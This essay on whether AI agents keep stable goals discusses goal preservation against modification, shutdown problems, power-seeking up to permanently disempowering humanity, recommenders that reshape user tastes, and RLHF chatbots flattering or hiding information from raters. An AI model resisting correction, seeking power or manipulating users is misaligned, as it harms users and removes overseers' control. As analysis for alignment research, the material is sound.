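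A later commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks the pull towards a fixed goal "will be absolutely tiny, if at all present". The commenter argues that if Bensinger's argument worked, people would be strategic about everything they do, and they aren't. The commenter also points out that what AI systems learn has always depended heavily on their training data, so we should be suspicious of an argument that leaves out the data.

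The point about people is weaker than it looks, because people can't edit their own brains. Someone who expects her values to change can make a vow, sign a contract or avoid certain company, but a program that could rewrite itself would have a much more reliable way to keep its goals from changing. The point about training data is harder to answer, because training may produce systems that don't predict changes in their own goals or have no preference against them.

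### Gandhi's pill

An older argument holds that any capable agent will try to keep its final goals. Steve Omohundro made it in 2008, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the usual reason. If an agent keeps its present goals, it is more likely to act on them later, and so to achieve them. It therefore has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals, though it will often want to change its subgoals as it learns more. Bostrom considers keeping goals more fundamental than survival for a program that can copy itself, since a copy with the same goals could carry on its work.

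A standard illustration is Gandhi, who values non-violence above everything else. Somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die, and he knows that some would if he took it. In symbols, an agent with a utility function U that could switch to another function V compares

E[U | keep U] with E[U | switch to V].

It uses U to judge both futures. An agent that has switched will pursue V, so it will usually do worse by U.

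*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies this to a very intelligent machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. The machine chooses the goal that would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps the one it has. But suppose a more powerful machine orders it to switch. Refusing would end all paperclip production, while the other machine would make a million paperclips in return for obedience. The paperclip machine should then give up its goal, because doing so would produce the most paperclips.

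Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or it might want to become compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than the agent is likely to gain from using it. Bostrom also mentions people who decide to have a child and expect to love it for its own sake, although they don't yet. John could have chosen college A for a similar reason, if he had known that he would come to love Alex.

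An agent can seem to change its goal when only its beliefs have changed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed machines that try to do what people want while remaining unsure what that is. Such a machine might be 95% sure that its owner wants coffee but see a 5% chance that fetching it would be a disaster. It would welcome a correction because that would help it do what the owner wants, which remains its final goal.

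The argument for goal preservation works if, as *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* puts it, the agent is "purely fixated upon maximising this function" and can predict which actions would alter it. nostalgebraist accepts this for such an agent, but points out that the argument doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal.

Suppose Gandhi's hatred of violence depended on his mood. He refuses the pill when he is calm, but takes it when he is furious because he then wants his enemies dead. In both moods he judges the future by the goal he has at that moment, as the argument requires, yet his goals change. So the argument gives us reason to expect him to stay non-violent only if he is already non-violent whenever he could take the pill.

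A man who takes a pill that makes him want to kill people will then refuse the antidote, which suggests that his goals will eventually stop changing. If an agent with shifting goals has a 1% chance each month of making its current goal permanent, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 months. This could happen even if its different goals conflict, but the agent must be able to make a change that it can't reverse in a later mood. The goal it ends up with would depend on which one it had when it got the chance.

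### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply to agents with any final goal, however silly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

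1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
2. When it abandons a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve anything.
3. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it isn't required to take any means to it.
4. So there is no time at which abandoning the goal makes the agent means-irrational.

One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines when a friend offers her cake. She has not failed at any goal she had on Tuesday.

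A commenter on the paper objects that Ronya could foresee the failure. If she keeps the goal, she will eat the cake and not fail, whereas if she gives it up, she will turn down the cake and fail once. The commenter concludes that since she has the goal on Monday, she should keep it. Southan replies that she doesn't fail in either case, because if she gives up the goal, it is no longer hers on Tuesday.

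The two of them are scoring the future differently. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day for ten days. At the end of the first day, it can switch to wanting cakes. It would then make 300 cakes a day and no more paperclips. If a cake counts for as much as a paperclip, there are at least four ways to compare its options:

| What the machine counts | Keeps its goal | Switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
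| The first day's output | 100 | 100 | Either |
| All ten days, by its first goal | 1,000 | 100 | Keep |
| Each day, by that day's goal | 1,000 | 2,800 | Switch |
| Failures at a goal it has at the time | 0 | 0 | Either |

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that agents which judge the future by their current utility function will resist changes to it, while agents which judge each moment by the function they have at that moment will want to modify themselves. Southan, Ward and Semler grant that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. They argue only that giving it up isn't irrational, not that agents will want to switch.

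The philosophical dispute is partly about what instrumental rationality is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes between what a person has reason to do and what would make her aims and intentions coherent. If rationality requires only coherence, Ronya can achieve it either by taking the means to her goal or by dropping the goal. She might still have a good reason to keep it, for example if eating cake made her happy. Southan also considers this kind of reason, but assumes a machine that has no well-being to lose.

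In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic suspects that the disagreement is only about words. The critic is worried about machines that care about something in the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder. Whatever we call this, such a machine would act to prevent a change that led to murders. Another objection in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* puts the same idea in symbols. Future machines may well maximise

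E[Σ V₀(sₜ)],

where V₀ stands for the machine's values now and sₜ for the state of the world at time t. This is the rule of judging all ten days by the first goal. The objector expects people to build machines like this because people are roughly like this themselves, and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't.

Both sides can be right, since rationality may allow a machine to drop its goals and people may still build machines that keep them. To predict what Alice will do, we need to know how she judges her nights as a wolf. If she judges them by her human values, she will build a cage. If she judges every night by the values she has that night, she may let the wolf roam free, and if a wolf's values are easier to satisfy, she may look for a way to remain one.

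### Values that negotiate

According to another reply to nostalgebraist, a system that learns has something closer to a continuous distribution over possible values than to a list of separate goals, each either present or absent. The situation affects which values guide the system, and the distribution changes as the system meets new situations. The system has these values because they helped it deal with the situations it learned from.

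An agent may need a new value in a new kind of situation. Suppose Nora tries to be kind and never steals or kills. She now has some money to give away, and these values don't determine which charity she should choose. She considers utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most well-being. It gives her a clear answer about charities, but it also applies to situations that her older values already covered. For example, it might require her to steal from a rich neighbour and give the money to the poor.

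Her older values now conflict with the new one, and she has to reconcile them. She could revise utilitarianism so that it forbids theft, use it only to choose charities, or give it up. She might do this again each time she found another conflict. The commenter thinks that moral philosophy often works like this, and that machines that can acquire values would probably do something similar.

This suggests an answer to the argument from Gandhi's pill. If an agent's present values aren't enough to guide it, it may have reason, by those values, to acquire a new one. It can therefore protect what it cares about without refusing all change. It will look for a new value that provides the missing guidance and disturbs the old ones as little as possible.

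The two accounts partly agree. The commenter also expects a system's existing values to bargain with each other, and thinks that if they were intelligent enough, they would agree on a joint policy. The system would then act as though it had a utility function, as Bensinger expects of Alice. But Alice's compromise settles her goals for good, whereas Nora may need another negotiation whenever she meets a situation her values don't cover. A utility function fitted to Nora's behaviour before she had any money to give away would not include how she chooses charities.

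The accounts also have different implications for safety. If a machine has one exact goal, a small error in it could be disastrous. If people and machines both have distributions of values, the distributions can partly overlap, and the commenter expects even an imperfect match to be worth something. That seems reasonable for everyday situations, but it is less reassuring if the overlapping values are not the ones that guide the machine in a new situation.

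### Agents that stop at good enough

An agent could also become a satisficer instead of settling on a utility function. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a standard, even if a better one is available. Suppose Alice and the wolf each consider a payoff of 5 good enough. The compromise gives them 6 each, so neither needs to seek 9 by caging the other, and they can keep their agreement without any threat of punishment.

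A satisficer is different from a maximiser with a modest goal. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to keep counting them. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that there are 32, and each check removes nine tenths of its remaining doubt. It would be 99% sure after one check and 99.9% sure after two. A maximiser would go on checking for ever if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. A satisficer that needed to be 99% sure could stop after the first check.

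A satisficer can also examine how it makes choices and find no reason to change, since its results are already good enough. This is why a commenter in the same discussion suggests satisficers as a possible exception to the claim that only agents with a utility function will be content to stay as they are. But a satisficer might have no reason to refuse to become a maximiser either, because that could also be good enough, so it won't necessarily stay as it is. Alice's agreement is more likely to last if her standard for "good enough" includes keeping things as they are.

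### Money that the next goal can spend

Goal preservation is one part of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Resources and survival are the usual examples, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also includes self-improvement. If the thesis is right, it might not matter whether an agent's goals are fixed. One reply to nostalgebraist argues that a mind whose goals kept changing would still want most of the same means, so people who assume a fixed goal are mostly simplifying.

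The opposing argument is that an agent with a contextual utility function might undo its own work. A machine could collect money to make paperclips, then start wanting to destroy itself. Or it could come to want money for its own sake and stop collecting it once it had enough. On this view, we can't predict such a machine's long-term behaviour just by asking what would be useful for most goals.

Suppose a machine adopts one of ten goals at random each morning. Nine of them lead it to save $10, and the tenth leads it to give all its money away. Although it saves on 90% of days, it has only a 4% chance of getting through 30 days without giving everything away, and in the long run it has about $90 on average. A machine that always saved would have $1,000 after 100 days. So a machine whose goals mostly favour saving will keep building up savings only if its other goals leave the money alone.

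A machine that foresees these changes has less reason to save. Suppose spending $100 now would be worth 100 by its present goal, and investing it would produce $150 next month. If the machine's goal may change by then, and it would spend the money on the new goal, investing is worth 150 times the chance that its present goal lasts. It should invest only if this chance is more than two thirds. A naive machine would invest anyway, because it wouldn't expect its goal to change.

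A sophisticated machine, which foresees that its goal will change, also has a reason to keep its present goal, so it might spend its $100 on preventing the change. If it instead cares about whatever it will want later, it might keep its options open. Someone who doesn't know whether she will come to love the theatre or camping has a reason to keep her money until she finds out. Shifting goals would then make general resources more useful to her.

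The claim that shifting minds still seek the same means therefore needs several assumptions:

- Most of the agent's goals benefit from the same means.
- Its gains survive when its goal changes.
- It either doesn't expect its goals to change or cares about the goals it will have later.

Such a mind will undo its gains only if one of its goals leads it to give them up, that goal comes up often enough, and the gains are reversible. If the machine gives away money, it can earn more. But if one of its goals leads it to copy itself onto thousands of computers, it may not be able to remove every copy after its goals change. A machine with a 1% chance each day of taking some irreversible step has a 97% chance of taking it within a year, however often its goals change.

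The commenter who doubts that only utility maximisers are stable also argues that an agent's actions have to add up to change the world much, so an agent that has had a large effect probably took most of its actions in the same direction. This is a good reason to expect the most influential agents to look more like maximisers than agents in general do, but we can't infer from it how often an agent with shifting goals will become influential.

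Even a fixed set of goals might not produce the behaviour that worries people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what serves one of an agent's final goals may not serve the whole set. Suppose a machine wants to deliver coffee and to obey its owner, who has just told it to switch itself off. If staying on is worth 5 for the coffee and −20 for the disobedience, the machine should switch itself off. If its goals depended on the situation, we would also need to know whether it still cared about obedience when the order came.

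The strength of a goal matters as well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses formal results, including some by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, according to which superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. People sometimes pay to do this too, as when they buy a refundable ticket. A further argument is needed to show that this tendency would be strong enough in a machine to lead it to permanently disempower humanity. For a machine with shifting goals, that argument would also have to show that the tendency would last long enough for the machine to carry out the plan, or that the machine could do the damage before its goals changed.

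## A recommender system that changes what its user wants

A machine with stable goals can still go wrong if it works for someone whose goals change, especially if its own actions change them. Designers usually represent the person by one fixed reward function and have the machine maximise the total reward. According to IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also respect their values.

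Suppose Nora signs up to a video service that shows her either documentaries or short clips each week. At first, a week of documentaries is worth 1 to her and a week of clips is worth 0.5. After one week of clips, her tastes change permanently, and a week of clips is then worth 2 and a week of documentaries 0. The service plans her first ten weeks.

| Tastes used to score the ten weeks | Documentaries throughout | Clips throughout |
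|---|---|---|
| Her first tastes | 10 | 5 |
| The tastes she has each week | 10 | 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5 |
| Her tastes after a week of clips | 0 | 20 |

The service should show documentaries if we judge by her first tastes, and clips if we judge by her tastes at each moment. In scoring clips at 18.5, we also assumed that a point is worth the same before and after her tastes change, which was the difficulty with John's two marriages. If we halved the later values, clips would score 9.5 and documentaries would score higher.

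### A reward that depends on the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of such cases. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the machine takes an action a and receives a reward, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on s and a. The paper adds a second variable, θ, for the state of the person, including her tastes, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she would rate what happens. In slightly simplified notation, the reward is r(θ, s, a), and each action can change both s and θ.

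After adding θ to the model, we still have to choose which θ scores each step. If θₜ is the person's state at step t, the service could maximise Σ r(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ), which gave clips a total of 18.5, or Σ r(θ₀, sₜ, aₜ), which gave them 5. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of tastes the person could come to have. Nora's case is ambiguous because documentaries are best according to her first tastes and clips are best according to her later ones.

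They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it changes the course the person's tastes would have taken if the machine had done nothing. Suppose Nora would have gone on watching documentaries without the service, so showing her documentaries counts as doing nothing.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

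| Objective | Tastes that score each week | Choice for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that week | Clips |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Clips |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Documentaries |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the service | Documentaries |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that week, but the service may not alter how they develop | Documentaries |
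| Myopic reward | Those she has that week, with no planning ahead | Documentaries |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All sets, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Documentaries |

Under real-time reward, the service gains by giving Nora tastes that are easier to satisfy. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Final reward is worse, because it ignores what she thought before the change. Even over a single week, it favours clips, which she would rate at 2 afterwards, over documentaries, which she would rate at 1. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and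 the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. A chatbot trained this way can gain by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

Initial reward seems to protect Nora only because she joined with a taste for documentaries. If she had joined after a month of watching clips elsewhere, the service would show her clips and try to stop her old interests from returning. Asking her again every month might not help, because if the service has kept her tastes in place, she will say she is happy with them.

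Maximising a user's initial reward can also move them away from the tastes that reward is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he now rates every step at −10. An assistant using the natural-shifts objective would do the same, because without the assistant he would never have tried poetry and would have kept his ambition.

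Limiting how far ahead the system plans can remove its incentive to change Nora's tastes. Over one week, the service gets 1 from documentaries and 0.5 from clips, so it gains nothing by changing them. Over two weeks, clips win by 2.5 to 2. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-way changes like hers, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it. But planning less far ahead doesn't prevent influence that raises reward immediately. Misleading headlines get clicks today and make readers distrust the site tomorrow, and only a system that plans ahead takes account of the lost trust. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

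The two most cautious objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoid unwanted influence, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples they lead the system to do nothing. That is a poor result for a tutor or a therapy program, whose purpose is to change people. Under ParetoUD, the service could switch Nora to a better documentary series worth 1.2 by her first tastes and 0.1 by her later ones, because both values are improvements, but it could not show her even one week of clips.

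There may be no general formula that fixes this, because good and bad influence can look identical in the model. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and welcome afterwards. In another, a fitness program can nudge a tired woman off her sofa, which she also dislikes beforehand and welcomes afterwards. The rewards and the effects of each action are the same in both cases, yet many people would approve only of the nudge. Nora's case gives the same result if we swap the labels, so that a week of documentaries cures her of clips. Someone could object that the model omits whatever distinguishes the cases, such as whether the system deceived anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is part of the problem, but doubt that designers could include every such fact.

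### Preferences over courses of change

The counterfactual reply can include some of them. Nora could rank whole courses of events, including how her tastes would develop, and the service could maximise that ranking. Suppose it also offers opera, with the same numbers as clips, so that opera is worth 0.5 to her at first and 2 later, while documentaries fall to zero. Nora might be delighted to become an opera lover but horrified to become a clip addict. A utility function that assigns 12 to ten weeks of opera, 10 to ten weeks of documentaries and 5 to ten weeks of clips represents this preference, even though her tastes at each moment would not distinguish opera from clips. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which people can rate the change from one set of tastes to another.

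They also prove that the reply is mathematically sound. For any utility function over courses of events, including changes in the person, an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function has the same best policies. In the proof, the state includes the whole history and all the reward comes at the end. But a designer must choose the utility function before using this result, so it doesn't help with the choice.

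To make the choice Nora's way, the service needs to know how her tastes would develop under each schedule and how she ranks the results. With two kinds of programme there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ten-week schedules, and with ten kinds there are ten billion, so she would have to rank them by a few general features. The service would also need to know her attitude to risk, because it can't be sure how she will change.

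Carroll and colleagues suggest basing the forecasts on other users who have already been in each state of mind. This works only if people in the same state give the same ratings and change in the same ways. The service would learn how clip lovers feel about clips, but not whether Nora wants to become a clip lover.

The service may also misjudge from Nora's viewing habits whether she has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how a system that rarely shows users some category learns little about whether they like it. If someone temporarily adds that category to their feeds, the system learns from their responses and changes their feeds afterwards. So if Nora watches more clips after a week of them, the service may have changed her taste or only discovered a taste she already had, and her later clicks could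 look the same in both cases.

The service can learn the user's preferences about how her tastes change only if she has such preferences. People clearly have some. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which users report choosing what to watch strategically, and models people who ignore some recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting. But Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that someone choosing from a streaming service has complete preferences even over the films, and the user has probably given less thought to the 1,024 ways her tastes might develop.

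Asking the user what she wants may also shape her preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude this from the fact that the preferences people state depend on how the question is put. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether designers could use this deliberately, by wording questions so that people's answers fitted the preference model the learning program assumed. With one new wording, the program learned a reward function that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than with the control question, but the difference was not statistically significant.

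A person's preferences about how her life should go can also change over time. The woman who gave up unhealthy food later asks her assistant to forget the rule and order a burger. Both requests may express such a preference, and the assistant has to decide which one to follow. Nora might likewise rank the clip course last in January and first in March, just as John's ranking of his two lives depended on which one he had lived. The counterfactual reply therefore works best for the few changes that a person has thought about and would judge the same way before and after.

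### Standards for the role

A designer could try to discount the March ranking because clips have distorted it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that the designer can't tell from preferences alone which ones are distorted. To call one of Nora's tastes an addiction and another a discovery, the designer needs some idea of what is good for her.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They reject the assumption of the usual approach, which they call "preferentist", that utility functions represent human values adequately. One reason is that people can't always weigh one value against another. Nora may have no rate at which she would trade knowledge of the world for laughter, in which case her preferences have gaps. Another reason is that people construct preferences from their values, and a ranking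 leaves those values out. If the service has only Nora's ranking of documentaries above clips, it can't predict whether she would like a history podcast, but it could make a good guess if it also had the information that she wants to understand how the world came to be as it is.

They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people are usually willing to trade one aim against another. For a system that helps a person over many years, they consider why that person's preferences change. If Nora was wrong about what clips were like, the system could serve the preferences she would have with better information. If her values drift, or she decides to change them, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, so more information can't settle which the system should follow.

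They propose instead that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. In their view, chatbot training already works roughly like this, because raters judge whether each answer is helpful, harmless or true, and few say what they want for themselves.

The standard for a general assistant is the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits it is unsure what a person wants and doesn't assume her preferences in one setting carry over to another. It helps her understand her options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values grow without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. A video service that followed this ideal might tell Nora that people who try clips often stop watching documentaries, and let her set a weekly limit. It would not use clips to make her easier to please.

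One objection is that the standards rely on the distinction they were meant to provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an assistant should allow what a user wants to change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, but acknowledge that nobody has a clear account of which kinds are acceptable. The ideal rules out trickery, but it is less useful for judging a service that honestly offers Nora a clip she enjoys, and then another.

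A service might also use its role as an excuse to overrule Nora. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that role-based standards may sometimes override preferences to support people's relationships and institutions. If she asks for clips in March and gets a documentary about glaciers, she could fairly complain that nobody consulted her. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that negotiating the standards may end up endorsing bad values if the people negotiating hold them. Its remedy is a minimum standard, which someone would still have to write. No agreement could override this standard, even though it would rule out many preferences that people actually have.

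Standards can go out of date as well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix their target when designers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. This is also true when the data describe good assistance. *Positive Alignment* lists public deliberation among existing approaches. Deliberation would let people revise the standards, but only if they repeat it.

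Kanwal and Tran combine Carroll and colleagues' model with standards for how a person's preferences should change. They want designers to govern these changes so that they are coherent, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They also distinguish layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. A clip might satisfy Nora's want for a laugh while working against her idea of herself as a curious person. They limit a system's influence by comparing it with a baseline policy, so the choice of baseline affects how much influence the system is judged to have. If every rival service would have shown Nora clips anyway, a service that got her addicted to clips might count as having had no influence on her.

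A designer can still write a utility function, even for obedience to a norm. The function could assign 1 to every course of events in which the video service keeps to Nora's weekly limit and 0 to the rest. This is Shah's construction for the twitching robot, applied to a rule that somebody has a reason to want. The function is short because the rule is short, but the designer first has to get the rule from Nora or from a negotiated standard.

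## A maze-solving network whose goal depends on the situation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. The designer chooses the rewards but doesn't write a goal into the program, so the program can end up pursuing something else even when the designer knows exactly which behaviour to reward. A simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes has become a standard example of this.

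### The cheese and the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to steer the mouse to the cheese, which was always in the top-right corner of the maze during training. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still solve mazes it had never seen, so it had learned the skill they wanted but not the goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

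Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward, so training favoured neither. More varied training can reward one without the other. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated a similar experiment with a video game in which a character collects a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, the character later ran past coins in the middle. When the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the character learned to collect coins wherever they were.

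Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the inner workings of one of Langosco's networks. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five square at the top right, which is 4% of a 25-by-25 maze. This variety changed the mouse's behaviour, but not enough to make it always go to the cheese. When the cheese was outside that square, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner and occasionally to neither.

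They looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of them. Three distances gave a better prediction:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the fork to the cheese, in steps along the path
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line

The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. Together, the distances correctly predicted the result in 82.4% of the mazes that Mini and colleagues had not used for fitting, which removed slightly more than a third of the errors.

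The method they used, logistic regression, gives each distance a weight, adds everything up to a score s, and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With invented weights, the score might be

s = 3 − 0.15a − 0.1b − 0.1c,

where a, b and c are the three distances in the order above. If they are 4, 6 and 4, the score is 1.4 and the mouse has an 80% chance of reaching the cheese. If they are 15, 12 and 8, the score is −1.25 and the chance is 22%. We can read s as the gap between the utility of the cheese and the utility of the corner in that maze, which makes the formula a contextual utility function. It is much shorter than a record of 5,000 choices, and it predicts new ones.

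### Does the goal really change?

A mouse that goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another might still have a fixed goal. Suppose it values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 15, and each step it has to take reduces the value by 10%. In both mazes the corner is ten steps away, so it is worth 5.2. In the first maze the cheese is five steps away and worth 5.9, so the mouse goes to the cheese. In the second the cheese is eight steps away and worth 4.3, so the mouse goes to the corner. Its utility function is the same in both mazes, as Nora's was with and without butter.

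However, a mouse like this would respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also mattered, even after controlling for the number of steps. The network receives a picture of the whole maze, so the effect isn't due to distant cheese being out of sight.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two. The distance in steps and the straight-line distance are closely correlated, and in a second batch of runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. A slightly more complex fixed function could also explain why cheese near the corner is more attractive. If the mouse gained a little on every turn from being near the corner, plus a bonus for reaching the cheese, it would lose less by making a detour to cheese near the corner.

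The researchers have had to revise their account before. Their first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, included a fourth feature, the distance from the fork to the corner, whose effect had the opposite sign to what they expected. They later attributed this effect to a statistical artefact. In the same write-up, they admit that they had at first dismissed runs that ended at neither the cheese nor the corner as exceptions, because they expected to find just two goals.

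### Inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the high numbers in eleven of these channels moved with it.

To check that the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the numbers in them with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single number out of 32,768 often sent the mouse towards the matching spot, though this worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network probably track the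 cheese too.

The network keeps track of where the cheese is and uses that information to choose a path, so saying that the mouse seeks the cheese is more than a convenient way to describe its movements. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who sees only a policy, doesn't have this kind of evidence.

A later paper, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, studies the same network and suggests that the fault may lie in particular channels that don't work reliably in mazes unlike those used in training. If so, some of what looks like a change of goal could be a failure to register the cheese. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) tries to prevent the problem by having a language model read mazes as grids of numbers and comment on how the training might go wrong. One of the model's suggestions was that the mouse might learn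 to go to a fixed location.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze to study another remedy. Minimax regret training aims to minimise the mouse's largest regret in any maze, which is close to the rule Ida used against Joe. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so this training should concentrate on those mazes, even if they are rare.

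### Shard theory

Alex Turner, who worked on the maze project, is one of the main proponents of shard theory. According to this theory, reinforcement learning gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one goal. When the system gets a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it in that situation, so each shard is most active in situations like those where it was useful before. Otto might have one shard that makes him buy a sandwich when he smells bread and another that makes him save when he looks at his bank balance.

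We can write the theory as a contextual utility function with some structure:

u(x, c) = w₁(c)u₁(x) + w₂(c)u₂(x) + …

Each shard i has a fixed function uᵢ, and the context c determines its weight wᵢ. Suppose the mouse's cheese shard assigns 1 to the cheese and 0 to the corner, and its corner shard does the reverse. Suppose also that the corner shard always has a weight of 0.5, while the cheese shard has a weight of 0.8 when the cheese is close and 0.3 when it is far away. The mouse then goes to the cheese if it is close and to the corner otherwise.

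This formula could fit any behaviour without some account of how the weights are set. According to shard theory, a shard's weight should depend on how closely the present situation resembles those in which training strengthened the shard. In training, the mouse earned its rewards by moving towards cheese that was near the top-right corner and usually near the mouse too. The mouse should therefore be more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese is closer to that corner, and when it is closer to the mouse. Both effects were found.

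Turner had also proposed in advance to test whether straight-line distance mattered after accounting for the number of steps. This counts in the theory's favour, but the evidence for that effect is the weakest of the three. The other two effects fit shard theory, but a fixed utility function could also explain them, so the mouse is more an illustration of the theory than a confirmation of it.

One commenter on the maze research objects that we can't learn much about capable systems from such a weak network. He predicts that as such a network gets better at finding cheese, "it wants the cheese" will become both the simplest and the most accurate description of it. The coin experiment gives his prediction some support, since the better-trained character did have a simple goal. But Shah and colleagues got that result by varying the coin's position, so it doesn't show that greater ability alone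 would have produced a simple goal.

### Wanting each step or wanting the end

Some people expect capable AI systems, like the mouse, to have different goals in different contexts. Their argument can start with two agents, the planner and the stepper, that both learn to travel from A through B and C to D, where they get a reward.

| Location | What the planner wants | What the stepper wants | What both do |
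|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | B | Go to B |
| B | D | C | Go to C |
| C | D | D | Go to D |

The planner and the stepper both take the best route every time, so training on this route can't favour either of them. If a flood destroyed the path from B to C, the planner would look for another way to D, while the stepper would still want to get to C. If we put the stepper at a new place, E, we can't predict from its training what it will want there. We can't be sure what the planner will want there either, because it might have learned to want D only in the places where it trained.

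Defenders of this view also argue that the stepper is simpler because it doesn't need a map or an ability to plan, which is true when it has only three wants to store. But if training covers 1,000 places and any of them can be the destination, the stepper needs a want for each of 999,000 combinations of location and destination, while the planner needs one map and one method for finding routes. Training on a wide range of tasks therefore gives planning an advantage that this small example doesn't show.

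### Counting utility functions

A second argument for expecting contextual utility functions is that there are far more of them. Suppose the mouse can end up at the cheese, at the corner or back at the start, and that each of these is either good (1) or bad (0). There are 2³ = 8 such utility functions. If there are two kinds of maze, and any of the eight can apply in each, there are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, of which only eight are the same in both kinds. With ten kinds there are 8¹⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and still only eight are the same throughout, or one in about 134 million. On this argument, a network almost certainly starts with a contextual function because its initial settings are random, and rewarding it for good performance doesn't select against such functions.

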